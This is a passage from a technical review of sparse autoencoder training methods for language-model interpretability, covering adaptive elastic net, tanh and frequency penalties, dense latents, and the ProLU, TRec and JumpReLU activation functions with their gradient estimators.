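A ReLU encoder can only change its output this fast if it has large weights. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights moderate, so the encoder can't match the lasso solution, and that the latents with hard-to-match targets fall below the ReLU's cutoff, where they receive no gradient and never recover. They prove results about how sensitive the ideal activations are, but the claim that hard-to-match targets cause dead latents is an interpretation.

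If they are right, concave penalties should make the problem worse. In the example, the lasso's activations change steeply but continuously, while the best output under the square root jumps. The square-root runs had more silent latents, which fits this prediction. Farrell's runs don't clearly support it, since he described the losses under L1 and his concave penalty as similar.

Their remedy keeps L1 but gives each latent its own weight, and adds a small penalty on squared activations:

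½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) + λ₂(f₁² + f₂² + …)

They call this an adaptive elastic net, after two older methods in statistics. The adaptive lasso penalizes a coefficient less if a first estimate of it was large, and the elastic net adds a squared penalty to the lasso to stabilize it when predictors are correlated. In the SAE, the weight is

wᵢ = √(reference / average activation of latent i)

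The average includes tokens on which the latent is inactive. The reference is the mean of these averages over the most active 5% of latents. The training code keeps every weight between 0.01 and 10, and uses equal weights until the latents have had time to develop.

The adaptive weight is closely related to the square-root penalty, whose slope is also proportional to one over a square root. But the square-root penalty depends on the activation on the current token, while the adaptive weight depends on the latent's average over many tokens, which makes it harsher on rare concepts. A latent that fires at a strength of 5 on one token in 10,000 has an average of 0.0005. If the reference is 0.05, its weight is 10, so each of its activations shrinks ten times as much as it would under plain L1 with the same λ₁. The square-root penalty would barely shrink an activation of 5.

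The formula also limits how much shrinkage the method can remove. Every latent outside the top 5% has an average no higher than the reference, so its weight is at least 1 and it receives at least the full L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that shrinkage disappears in an idealized version where the penalty on genuine latents becomes negligible, but these settings are far from that ideal.

The squared penalty is meant to provide the stability. With λ₂ = 0.0001, their theorem guarantees that the best activations move at most 35 times as far as the input. This guarantee is weak, and both pairs of similar directions in the example above already satisfy it without the squared penalty.

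They compared the method with TopK on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, and on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 131,072 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the original vectors that the reconstruction captures:

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
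| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The adaptive SAE kept more latents alive in five of the six comparisons, but its reconstructions were worse in all six, and much worse on Llama. It did better on synthetic data with very similar directions, cutting dead latents from 96.5% to 41.0% and raising explained variance from 0.547 to 0.665 at an L0 of about 32.

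The comparison overstates the remedy's advantage on dead latents. Gao and colleagues prevent most dead latents in TopK SAEs by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues initialized the weights randomly and left out the auxiliary loss to see how each design performs without it. TopK also has no L1 penalty, so its dead latents can't be evidence that L1 causes dead latents.

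It isn't clear why the remedy works where it does. Chaudhry and colleagues say latents are used more evenly because the highly active ones are penalized more heavily, but their formula penalizes those latents the least.

Shrinkage remained as well. At an L0 of 128 on Pythia-70M, the ratio of the reconstructions' summed absolute entries to those of the original vectors was 0.954 for TopK and 0.876 for the adaptive SAE. Even unbiased SAEs with the same explained variances would have ratios of roughly 0.95 and 0.92. TopK therefore about matches its unbiased ratio, while the adaptive SAE is about 5% below its own.

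## Why did the tanh penalty improve the scores but give less interpretable latents?

Anthropic's interpretability team had trained SAEs on a language model's MLP layers, but they recovered less of the downstream loss than the team had hoped. The team came to believe that shrinkage was partly responsible, so Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Bricken replaced L1 with the tanh penalty, which they took from a 2008 paper by Hurley and Rickard. They reported the results in a short note in *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's series of informal research reports.

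They chose tanh because it pushes marginal activations toward zero as hard as L1 does but barely shrinks strong ones. The tanh SAEs were a Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered, "often by a wide margin", but their latents were much harder to interpret.

### Too many dense latents

Jermyn and colleagues traced the problem to high-frequency latents, which were much more common in the tanh SAEs than in the L1 SAEs. The densest fired on more than 10% of tokens. When a latent fires on 1 token in 1,000, a person can look for what those examples have in common, but the label for a latent that fires on 1 token in 5 has to describe a fifth of all text.

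They varied both penalty parameters over a wide range and tried several small changes to the SAE's architecture, but the dense latents remained. They then stopped pursuing the tanh penalty. They still expected that high loss recovery would require fixing shrinkage, quite possibly with another modified penalty, and considered Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning a promising alternative.

The published evidence is limited. The update presents its notes as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The tanh note's only measurement is the 10% figure, and it doesn't identify the language model or report L0 values, counts of dense latents or interpretability scores. Farrell's experiments on GPT-2 small also complicate the finding, since his tanh SAEs had no such dense latents, while his SAEs with the a/(a + ε) penalty did.

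### Does L1 prevent dense latents?

One theory in the note is that L1 works partly because it keeps penalizing strong activations. Tanh levels off, so it penalizes a latent that is strongly active on a large share of tokens far less than L1 does, and training is less likely to suppress that latent.

In the simplest version of this theory, only the total push toward lower activations matters. Tanh pushes less on a latent that often fires strongly, so the latent can become dense. A large enough increase in the penalty should then compensate and eliminate the dense latents. Jermyn and colleagues tried increasing the penalty, but this did not eliminate them.

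That result may be weaker evidence than it seems. With the earlier settings of A = 0.4 and B = 2, tanh pushes an activation of 1 down about one-fourteenth as hard as L1 does. Multiplying A by 14 restores the push at that strength, but in the one-latent case it also silences every concept weaker than about 1.7, while a concept of strength 5 stays active and loses almost nothing. If dense latents fire mostly at high strengths, a bigger tanh penalty removes the weak latents first and leaves the dense ones alone. The failed prediction counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but L1's push on strong activations could still be what keeps latents sparse.

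Lowering B should have had a different effect, because the tanh penalty approaches L1 as B approaches zero. With B = 0.05, it still pushes down an activation of 5 with 94% of the force it applies near zero. A low enough B should therefore make dense latents as rare as under L1, but it should also bring back the shrinkage. Presumably no setting that Jermyn and colleagues tried removed the dense latents while keeping the better trade-off.

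Later designs provide a better test of whether L1 matters. JumpReLU SAEs leave an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise. Their penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how strongly they fire. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared them with TopK and gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Of the three, only the gated SAEs use an L1 penalty, and they tended to have fewer latents that fired on over 10% of tokens.

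Gated SAEs don't apply L1 to their magnitude estimates and have almost no shrinkage, so removing shrinkage doesn't have to produce dense latents. The tanh, TopK and JumpReLU designs all place little or no penalty on the strength of a latent that is already clearly active.

A direct test would keep the JumpReLU activation function and change only the penalty, from a count of active latents to L1. Rajamanoharan wrote in an online discussion that this swap gave a worse trade-off between error and L0. He guessed that it would also remove the high-frequency latents, because a gated SAE is roughly a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 loss, but his team hadn't checked.

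### A second look in June 2024

By June 2024, gated and TopK SAEs had both beaten the baseline on error and L0, and researchers at Anthropic wanted to know whether the gain came at the cost of interpretability, as it had with tanh. Cunningham and Conerly replicated the improvement and then counted how many latents fired often:

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on more than 1% of tokens | Latents firing on more than 0.1% of tokens |
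|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Baseline | 38 | 13 | 360 |

They write that both new designs have more dense latents than the baseline. TopK has more latents with density above 0.1% and more above 1%, even when its L0 is about half the baseline's. The gated SAE has 14 times as many as the baseline above 0.1%, but slightly fewer above 1%. Its extra latents are therefore between 0.1% and 1%, which is a different change from the one that made the tanh SAEs hard to read. The table doesn't count latents above 10%, the range that had caused concern.

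Cunningham and Conerly looked at that range separately because dense latents affect the reconstruction more than average. In a TopK SAE with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 1 token in 10, and most seemed uninterpretable. Some high-k runs had several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens for no clear reason. At k = 20, in an SAE with 256,000 latents on an 18-layer model, the densest latents didn't seem to be a problem. *Jumping Ahead* later reported the same pattern for JumpReLU SAEs, whose high-frequency latents were less interpretable than others but became more interpretable as the SAEs became sparser.

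Cunningham and Conerly concluded that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce dense latents, and that these latents are pathological at high L0. Because these methods achieve the same error with fewer active latents, researchers can train at a lower L0. They added that the tanh penalty may not have been as pathological as the team had thought, at least for wide and very sparse SAEs.

This is an argument by analogy, since they didn't train any new tanh SAEs. Unlike a tanh penalty, TopK limits the number of active latents on every token, so good TopK latents at k = 20 are only indirect evidence about tanh SAEs at a similar L0. Another note in the same update still uses the abandoned tanh experiment as its example of why L0 and loss recovered are only proxies for interpretability.

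### Why L0 doesn't register dense latents

L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. A hundred latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add 10 to L0, and so do 10,000 latents that each fire on 0.1%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in March 2025 to explain why JumpReLU SAEs develop dense latents. An L0 penalty doesn't specifically discourage a dense latent that reduces the error, provided other latents fire less to compensate.

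The usual way of scoring interpretability has a similar weakness. Researchers typically average the scores of randomly sampled latents, so a latent that fires constantly counts as much as one that almost never fires. In the *Jumping Ahead* SAEs with 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% of latents (at most 79) fired on more than 10% of tokens. A random sample of 100 would probably include none of them. Yet if there were 70 such latents, an average token would activate at least 7 of them, a noticeable part of what a person sees when reading the SAE's output.

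Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE in which a small group of dense latents reconstructs everything and each of the others detects one specific pair of tokens. Its average score would be excellent, although the dense latents would be uninterpretable. The researchers recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

They changed the training as well. If ω is a latent's firing frequency, estimated on each batch, the new penalty is the sum over all latents of

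λ · ω · (1 + ω/ω₀)

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the frequency ω and becomes larger than the first once ω exceeds ω₀, which Smith and colleagues set to 0.1 or 0.01. With ω₀ = 0.1, the total penalty is 1% higher than the ordinary one for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, and four times as high for one that fires on 30%.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents, and with ω₀ = 0.1 it barely changed the distribution of the rest. Reconstruction errors at a given L0 rose slightly but still compared favorably with those of TopK and gated SAEs.

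Smith and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict the latent's activations on new text. The plain average of these scores showed no clear pattern. The frequency-weighted average tended to be higher with the new penalty than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. With the new penalty, the weighted average also started to rise with L0 beyond a certain point, and Smith and colleagues couldn't explain why.

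They were not sure that the change was an improvement. They hadn't tested it on practical tasks such as steering a model, and the penalty may just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. Such a split lowers the total penalty. A single latent that fires on 30% of tokens has a penalty of 1.2λ, but ten latents that divide its firings equally have a total penalty of 0.39λ. Smith and colleagues note that gated SAEs might also be splitting dense latents in this way. If so, their low count of dense latents would be less of an advantage than it seems.

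A commenter made the more basic objection that dense latents might be the axes of a space in which the language model represents something on nearly every token. They would then fire often and look meaningless individually, and splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's structure even if its interpretability scores rose. The DeepMind team agreed that this was plausible and said they were offering the penalty as an idea to build on. They later used a version of it, a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents, to train *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of SAEs released for Google's Gemma 3 models.

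### What do dense latents represent?

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the language model. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. When they removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

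So the dense latents reflect something present in the model's activations on a large share of tokens. The training method still affects how an SAE represents it. The experiment doesn't rule out that a different penalty would lead an SAE to split the same signal among rarer latents or leave part of it out.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies above and below its average. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, on both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

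They could explain a substantial minority of the dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, as several of Farrell's dense latents seemed to do. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. Near the end of the model, some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and others help regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is. A language model plausibly needs this information on almost every token.

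The meaning of one group of latents seems to depend on the text. In one passage, a pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and had another language model judge which side of the pair the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when it saw examples from other passages.

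This matters for the tanh result because researchers usually interpret a latent by comparing its strongest activations across many unrelated texts. A latent with a different meaning in each text would look like noise under that method. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these directions instead have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

Even if the signal is real, the individual latents may be arbitrary. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. When several latents are active together most of the time, many sets of directions reconstruct the data about equally well, and training does little to favor the ones a person would find meaningful.

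Anthropic also revised its view of dense latents. Its team had often assumed they were noise, Chen and Batson write in *Circuits Updates* (2025). The two examined the ten densest of 30 million latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers. They found plausible interpretations for six, including latents for commas, newlines and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. They had expected training to split dense latents into more specific ones, since so many latents were available. Because these ten remained dense, Chen and Batson suspected that all ten have an interpretable role.

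None of this shows that the tanh SAEs had good latents. The later studies examined other designs, and Sun and colleagues worked on the residual stream, while the tanh note was about MLP layers. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Smith and colleagues found that more frequent latents were less interpretable at every sparsity level they tested.

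Frequent firing isn't generally a sign of a bad latent, though. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained from a new starting point with latents that don't. The reproducible ones fired more often on average and were more interpretable, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. The comparison covers latents of all frequencies, but most are far below 10%, so it is weak evidence about the densest ones.

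### What a better trade-off can hide

The tanh SAEs had lower error at the same L0, but the people who trained them still preferred the L1 latents. At least two things can improve the trade-off between error and L0 without making latents easier to understand. Cunningham and Conerly note that correcting shrinkage may greatly reduce the error without changing the decoder directions. Dense latents can also make up part of an SAE's L0, and each one reduces the error on a large share of tokens.

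The second possibility makes comparisons between penalties particularly unreliable. Suppose two SAEs both have an L0 of 40. In the first, 20 latents each fire on half of all tokens, so they supply 10 of the 40 active latents on an average token. In the second, every latent fires rarely. If the first has the lower error, the plot of error against L0 shows a Pareto improvement, but a person may be unable to label the frequent latents, which make up a quarter of those active on an average token. A histogram of firing frequencies would show the difference.

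The same caution applies to the square-root penalty, since Riggs and Brinkmann didn't compare the interpretability of its latents with that of L1 latents.

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs fairly well and still miss most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested recent SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features, which were the ones that occurred most often.

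## What does ProLU change, and why did it work?

*ProLU* (Taggart, 2024) kept the sparsity penalty and replaced the encoder's activation function. In a baseline SAE, a negative encoder bias keeps a latent silent when its concept is absent, but it also lowers every activation that gets through by the same amount. ProLU, short for proportional ReLU, uses the bias only to decide whether the latent fires. On one layer of GPT-2 small, it gave a better trade-off between downstream loss and L0 than ReLU. Why it did better is less clear, because Taggart had to invent gradients to train it, and those may account for some of the gain.

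### A bias that only selects

A baseline SAE computes a latent's output as ReLU(m + b), where b is the bias and m is the encoder's measurement of how far the input points along the latent's encoder direction. With a bias of −0.5, measurements of 0.6 and 2 become outputs of 0.1 and 1.5. The second measurement is about 3 times the first, but the second output is 15 times the first.

The encoder can partly compensate by lengthening its direction, since training fixes only the decoder's columns at length one. That gives the right answer at a single strength. If the direction is 1.25 times as long, the output is correct at 2, too low below it and too high above it:

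| m | ReLU, b = −0.5 | ReLU, b = −0.5, longer direction | ProLU, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.75 | 5 |

Taggart criticizes the baseline SAE for this effect. The effect does no harm if a concept always appears at the same strength, but it distorts any concept whose strength varies widely.

The last column follows from the definition:

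ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

Taggart calls the resulting property scale consistency. Once a latent is active, doubling the input doubles its output. If two inputs each activate the latent, its output on their sum is the sum of its two outputs. The ReLU does not meet the second condition. With a bias of −0.5, it outputs 0.1 for a measurement of 0.6 and 1.5 for a measurement of 2, which add up to 1.6. For the combined measurement of 2.6, it outputs 2.1.

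A positive bias has no effect in ProLU, because any m above zero then passes both conditions. A ReLU can make use of a positive bias, so this would have been a limitation if training had produced mostly positive biases. Taggart recalled that 80% to 99% of the learned biases were negative. He also tried a hybrid that switched to an ordinary ReLU wherever the bias was positive, and it made no notable difference.

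### The shrinkage that remains

In a baseline SAE, the bias's subtraction is easy to confuse with L1 shrinkage because the L1 penalty shrinks activations by lowering the bias. In the one-latent case, a ReLU encoder reaches the optimum of g − c/2 this way. But an encoder might also need a negative bias to filter out interference, and that bias would reduce its activations even if c were zero.

ProLU removes the subtraction, but the training loss still favors low activations. Training can still lower them by shortening a feature's encoder vector, which multiplies all of that feature's activations by the same factor.

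Suppose a concept has strength 1 or 5 equally often, and c = 0.4. If the latent outputs k times the true strength, the factor that minimizes squared error plus the L1 penalty is

k = 1 − c · mean(g) / (2 · mean(g²))

which is about 0.954. The ProLU latent therefore outputs 0.95 and 4.77, while the baseline latent outputs 0.8 and 4.8. The weak activation is much closer to its true value, and the strong one is slightly further away.

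Proportional shrinkage is also easier to undo. Wright and Sharkey's single multiplier per latent can remove only part of the error when the penalty subtracts a constant, but in this idealized ProLU example, a multiplier of 1.05 would restore both values exactly.

### Inventing a gradient for the bias

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss responds to a small change in it. With m = 2 and b = −0.5, a ProLU latent outputs 2, and it still outputs 2 if the bias moves to −0.51. Changing the bias affects the output only when m + b crosses zero, where the output jumps. The derivative with respect to the bias is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent would leave every threshold where it started.

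Taggart tried two substitute gradients. The simpler one copies the ReLU, where an active latent's output rises by 1 for each unit increase in m or b. The ReLU-like version of ProLU keeps the true gradient of 1 for m and also uses 1 for b.

The other uses a straight-through estimator, a made-up gradient that stands in for the derivative of a step function. To derive it, write ProLU as a product:

ProLU(m, b) = ReLU(m) · Thresh(m + b)

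Thresh is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. The product rule gives the following derivatives for positive m:

- with respect to m: Thresh(m + b) + m · Thresh′(m + b)
- with respect to b: m · Thresh′(m + b)

The true Thresh′ is zero wherever it exists. Taggart replaced it with Thresh itself, as researchers had already done to train networks with low-precision weights. The derivatives become 1 + m and m for an active latent, and both are zero for an inactive one.

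| Measurement, with b = −0.5 | ReLU-like: for m, for b | Straight-through: for m, for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (inactive) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1 | 1.6, 0.6 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 6, 5 |

The two versions of ProLU compute identical outputs and differ only in the gradients used in training. *ProLU PyTorch Implementation* (nqgl, 2024) therefore defines the output once and the gradients separately in two subclasses.

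The derivation leaves open both the choice of straight-through estimator and, as Taggart pointed out, its size. Thresh is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, but differentiating the square with the product rule gives twice the derivative. Any positive multiple of the estimator is therefore about as defensible as the one he used. He had found that these gradients worked before he derived them, and he still felt that he was missing part of the explanation.

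A commenter from OpenAI asked whether m needed the substitute, since its true gradient is available. Taggart was fairly sure he had tried using the substitute for the bias alone, with significantly worse results. Using it for m alone hadn't worked well either.

The formulas suggest a reason for the first of these failures. Write δ for the slope of the loss with respect to the latent's activation, so that δ is positive when a lower activation would reduce the loss. With the true gradient for m, the encoder's weights w stop changing when

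mean of δ · (x − b_d) over the active tokens = 0

Taking the inner product with w turns x − b_d into m, so the mean of δ · m is also zero. This mean is the straight-through gradient for the bias, so once the encoder's weights have settled, the gradient doesn't move the threshold, even if it's in a bad place. When the encoder's weights train with 1 + m instead, their gradient can be zero while the bias gradient isn't, so the threshold can keep learning. Taggart didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why the reverse combination failed.

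### The runs on GPT-2 small

Taggart trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, 16 times the number of entries in the residual stream vector. Each run used about 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, over about 100,000 training steps. At steps 25,000 and 50,000, he gave new starting weights to latents that fired on fewer than about 3 tokens in a million, to keep them from staying dead.

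He ran three sweeps of 30, 48 and 30 SAEs, varying the activation function, the sparsity penalty and its coefficient. The penalties were L1 and the square-root penalty that Riggs and Brinkmann had tested. When reviving a latent, he set the length of its encoder direction to 0.02 times the average in the first two sweeps and 0.2 times in the third. In the third sweep he also adjusted the range of penalty coefficients for each design, because the same coefficient produced very different sparsity across designs.

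Below an L0 of 25, ProLU with the straight-through gradient and the L1 penalty gave the best trade-off between downstream loss and L0. That combination had no runs above 25, where the best of the remaining designs was ProLU with the square-root penalty.

ProLU led throughout, but one design led below 25 and a different one led above it. That change may only reflect which SAEs were available in each range, so it's unclear from these runs whether the design that won below 25 would also have won above it.

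ProLU and the square-root penalty should work well together, because the penalty favors a jump in output that ProLU can produce and a ReLU can't. The penalty also reduces the shrinkage that remains with ProLU. In the example with strengths of 1 and 5 and c = 0.4, the best multiplier is about 0.99 with the square root and 0.954 with L1.

All of the runs used one layer of one small model, and the scores measured only error and sparsity. SAEs trained with the tanh penalty had scored well but were hard to interpret, so the scores don't show whether the ProLU latents were any easier to interpret.

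### The function or the gradient?

Taggart designed ProLU for scale consistency, but he doubted that this fully explained the results. The invented gradients aren't the gradients of the loss, so he expected ProLU SAEs to minimize their training loss no better than ReLU SAEs, and possibly worse. He checked this by plotting MSE against the L1 norm (the sum of the activations) instead of L0.

ProLU offered no general improvement over the baseline ReLU SAE on the measure that training directly optimizes. The baseline was on the frontier along its whole length, and the straight-through version of ProLU was also on it at lower levels of sparsity.

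The one-latent case shows why this should happen. A ReLU can produce exactly the activations that minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty, so no other activation function can achieve a lower loss. With strengths of 1 and 5, the average loss is 1.160 for the ReLU and 1.172 for ProLU, but ProLU has the lower squared error, 0.028 compared with 0.040. ProLU's loss is higher only because its larger activations increase the L1 penalty, and small activations are not in themselves a goal of training an SAE.

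L1 is only a proxy for L0, so an SAE can have a higher training loss and still have a better trade-off between downstream loss and L0. Taggart suggested that the invented gradients might happen to point towards a lower L0. If so, the gain would come less from scale consistency than from a lucky choice of gradient.

The same example supports his guess about the direction. When the ProLU latent's multiplier has settled at 0.954, δ is 0.31 at strength 1 and −0.06 at strength 5. The ReLU-like gradient uses the average of these, which is positive, so it lowers the bias and raises the threshold. The straight-through version trains its encoder differently, so its multiplier settles at about 0.958, where its gradient also lowers the bias. In this simple case, the threshold would keep rising until the latent stopped firing for the concept at strength 1.

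Silencing the latent removes a penalty of about 0.38 but adds about 1.0 of squared error, so the training loss rises even though L0 falls. The invented gradient therefore does favor sparsity more than the loss does, but in this example it does so by deleting a real activation. In a trained SAE, deletions would often add less error, because many weak activations are false or nearly useless. Overlapping latents can also counteract the drop in L0 by firing to make up for what a silenced latent no longer reconstructs.

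The missing runs above an L0 of 25 fit this account. The straight-through gradient with L1 produced only very sparse SAEs, even after Taggart adjusted the coefficients to make the designs overlap more. Another possible explanation is that he didn't lower that design's coefficient far enough.

Scale consistency hasn't been ruled out as an explanation, however. Taggart plotted the L1 norm against L0 and thought that reduced shrinkage could be part of why ProLU worked. He also suggested that the need for accurate magnitudes can push a ReLU encoder's biases toward zero, which lets through activations that a stronger bias would have blocked. ProLU can set a high threshold without changing the magnitudes of the activations that pass. If so, ProLU itself would lower L0, regardless of the gradient used to train it.

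Training ProLU SAEs with thresholds fixed in advance could separate the two explanations. The latents would then be scale-consistent, and the thresholds would need no gradient.

### The same function in 2014 and 2019

The idea began with a fixed threshold. Soon after Taggart's post appeared, David Krueger commented that one of his papers had introduced the function ten years earlier. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014) called it truncated rectified, or TRec. It outputs m if m is above a threshold θ, and zero otherwise.

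"Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features" reported that autoencoders for images tended to learn large negative biases. It traced these biases to the hidden units, which both select the directions used in a reconstruction and supply their coefficients. The gated SAE is based on nearly the same diagnosis.

Their argument against the biases is a more general form of Taggart's complaint. In their autoencoders, the encoder and decoder share the same weights. If W holds the weight vectors of the active units, a perfect reconstruction requires

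W(Wᵀx + b) = x

Leaving out the decoder's offset, if b is zero and the active weight vectors have length one and are at right angles, the reconstruction is exact for every x that they span, so the active units can together represent a whole region of inputs. A non-zero b shifts the reconstruction by Wb, so that solution no longer works. For a single unit, the reconstruction is then exact at one strength at most.

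Konda and colleagues set θ to 1.0 for every unit in most experiments. They didn't expect this to be optimal, but it worked well. They trained on squared error alone, without a sparsity penalty, and let gradients pass through active units as if the jump weren't there. After training, they removed the threshold and used a plain ReLU without a bias.

That last step would defeat the purpose of an SAE, because interpretability researchers need the sparsity at test time. Konda and colleagues wanted features for a classifier, which did better with the extra activations.

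They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, and gave the classifier no information about which pixels are neighbors. TRec's best result, after further training on the labels, was 64.1% accuracy, only slightly above the 63.9% that an older kind of autoencoder reached when it also dropped its biases at test time. TRec's advantage was clearer on large image patches, where its accuracy fell less than that of the older designs.

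TRec shows that an autoencoder can learn useful features with a fixed threshold and no invented gradient. Its experiments measured image classification and didn't compare error at equal L0, so they don't establish why ProLU worked. Taggart readily accepted TRec as a precedent and described his contribution as giving each latent its own threshold and defining gradients that let training adjust it.

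The function got its current name from *JumpReLU*, in which Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) used it to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that cause a wrong answer. They took networks already trained with ReLUs and raised the threshold from zero to a small positive value, κ. This blocks weak signals, including some that the alterations create, without retraining. SAE researchers later used the same operation to remove weak activations from trained SAEs.

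Raising κ gave more protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so Erichson and colleagues chose its value using validation data. In one test, they attacked a network already trained to resist altered images, and raising the threshold increased its accuracy from 60% to 70%. The attacker designed the alterations for the original ReLU network, which makes the defense look stronger than it would against an attacker who knew about the new threshold.

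TRec, JumpReLU and ProLU are the same function. ProLU with a negative bias b is JumpReLU with a threshold of −b, and ProLU with a positive bias is an ordinary ReLU applied to m. The methods differ in how they set the threshold. Konda and colleagues fixed it before training, Erichson and colleagues chose it afterwards, and Taggart's SAEs learned it.

### How JumpReLU SAEs learn the threshold

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a separate threshold for each latent, but they changed both the penalty and the gradient. They describe ProLU as closely related to their design but with a different straight-through estimator. Their SAE keeps an ordinary encoder bias alongside the threshold, so it has one more parameter per latent than a ProLU SAE.

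The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, or L0 itself. Each active latent adds λ to the penalty whether it fires at 0.6 or at 5, so there is no incentive to shorten the encoder direction. In the example with strengths of 1 and 5, the best multiplier is exactly 1, and the shrinkage that ProLU retains under L1 disappears.

Counting active latents creates the same difficulty as the threshold does, since the count is flat except where it jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved both problems by looking at the average loss over all inputs. For any one input, a tiny change in θ almost never matters. But across many inputs, a few always have a pre-activation (the encoder's value just before the activation function) close to θ, and moving θ switches the latent on or off for those. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, and its slope is

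(mean of 2θ · d·(x − x̂) for inputs exactly at the threshold − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active. Setting a borderline activation to zero would add the squared error in the first term and remove the penalty λ.

Suppose θ is 0.5, λ is 0.1, and each borderline activation is either genuine (true strength 0.5) or false (true strength 0). For a latent with the correct direction and no overlap, silencing a genuine activation adds 0.25 to the squared error, and silencing a false one subtracts 0.25. Raising the threshold is worthwhile if fewer than 70% of the borderline activations are genuine. If more are genuine, training lowers it.

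No input falls exactly on the threshold, so in practice training averages over a narrow window of width ε around it. Written as gradients for a bias b = −θ, to match Taggart's, the differences are:

| | For the pre-activation, when active | For the bias |
|---|---|---|
| ProLU, ReLU-like | 1 | 1 on every active token |
| ProLU, straight-through | 1 + m | m on every active token |
| JumpReLU SAE | 1 | θ/ε inside the window, 0 outside it |

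The count in the penalty gets a similar substitute, 1/ε inside the window and zero outside it.

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and fires at 5 on some token. A small change in the threshold would not affect the latent's output on that token, but with either ProLU gradient, the token still contributes to the threshold's update. With the straight-through version, it contributes more than a borderline token does. In a JumpReLU SAE, it contributes nothing, because only tokens with pre-activations in a small window around the threshold affect the update. That window extends slightly below the threshold, so it includes some tokens on which the latent nearly fired, where ProLU's gradients are zero.

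If the window is too narrow, few tokens fall inside it and the estimates are noisy, but if it's too wide, the estimates include tokens that a small change in the threshold wouldn't affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1. They found that this width worked across different models and layers, and that the shape of the window made little difference.

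The JumpReLU SAE changed both the penalty and the gradient, so its results don't show how much Taggart's gradients had limited ProLU's performance. The penalty does matter on its own. JumpReLU SAEs did worse when the DeepMind team trained them with L1, the penalty Taggart had used for ProLU.

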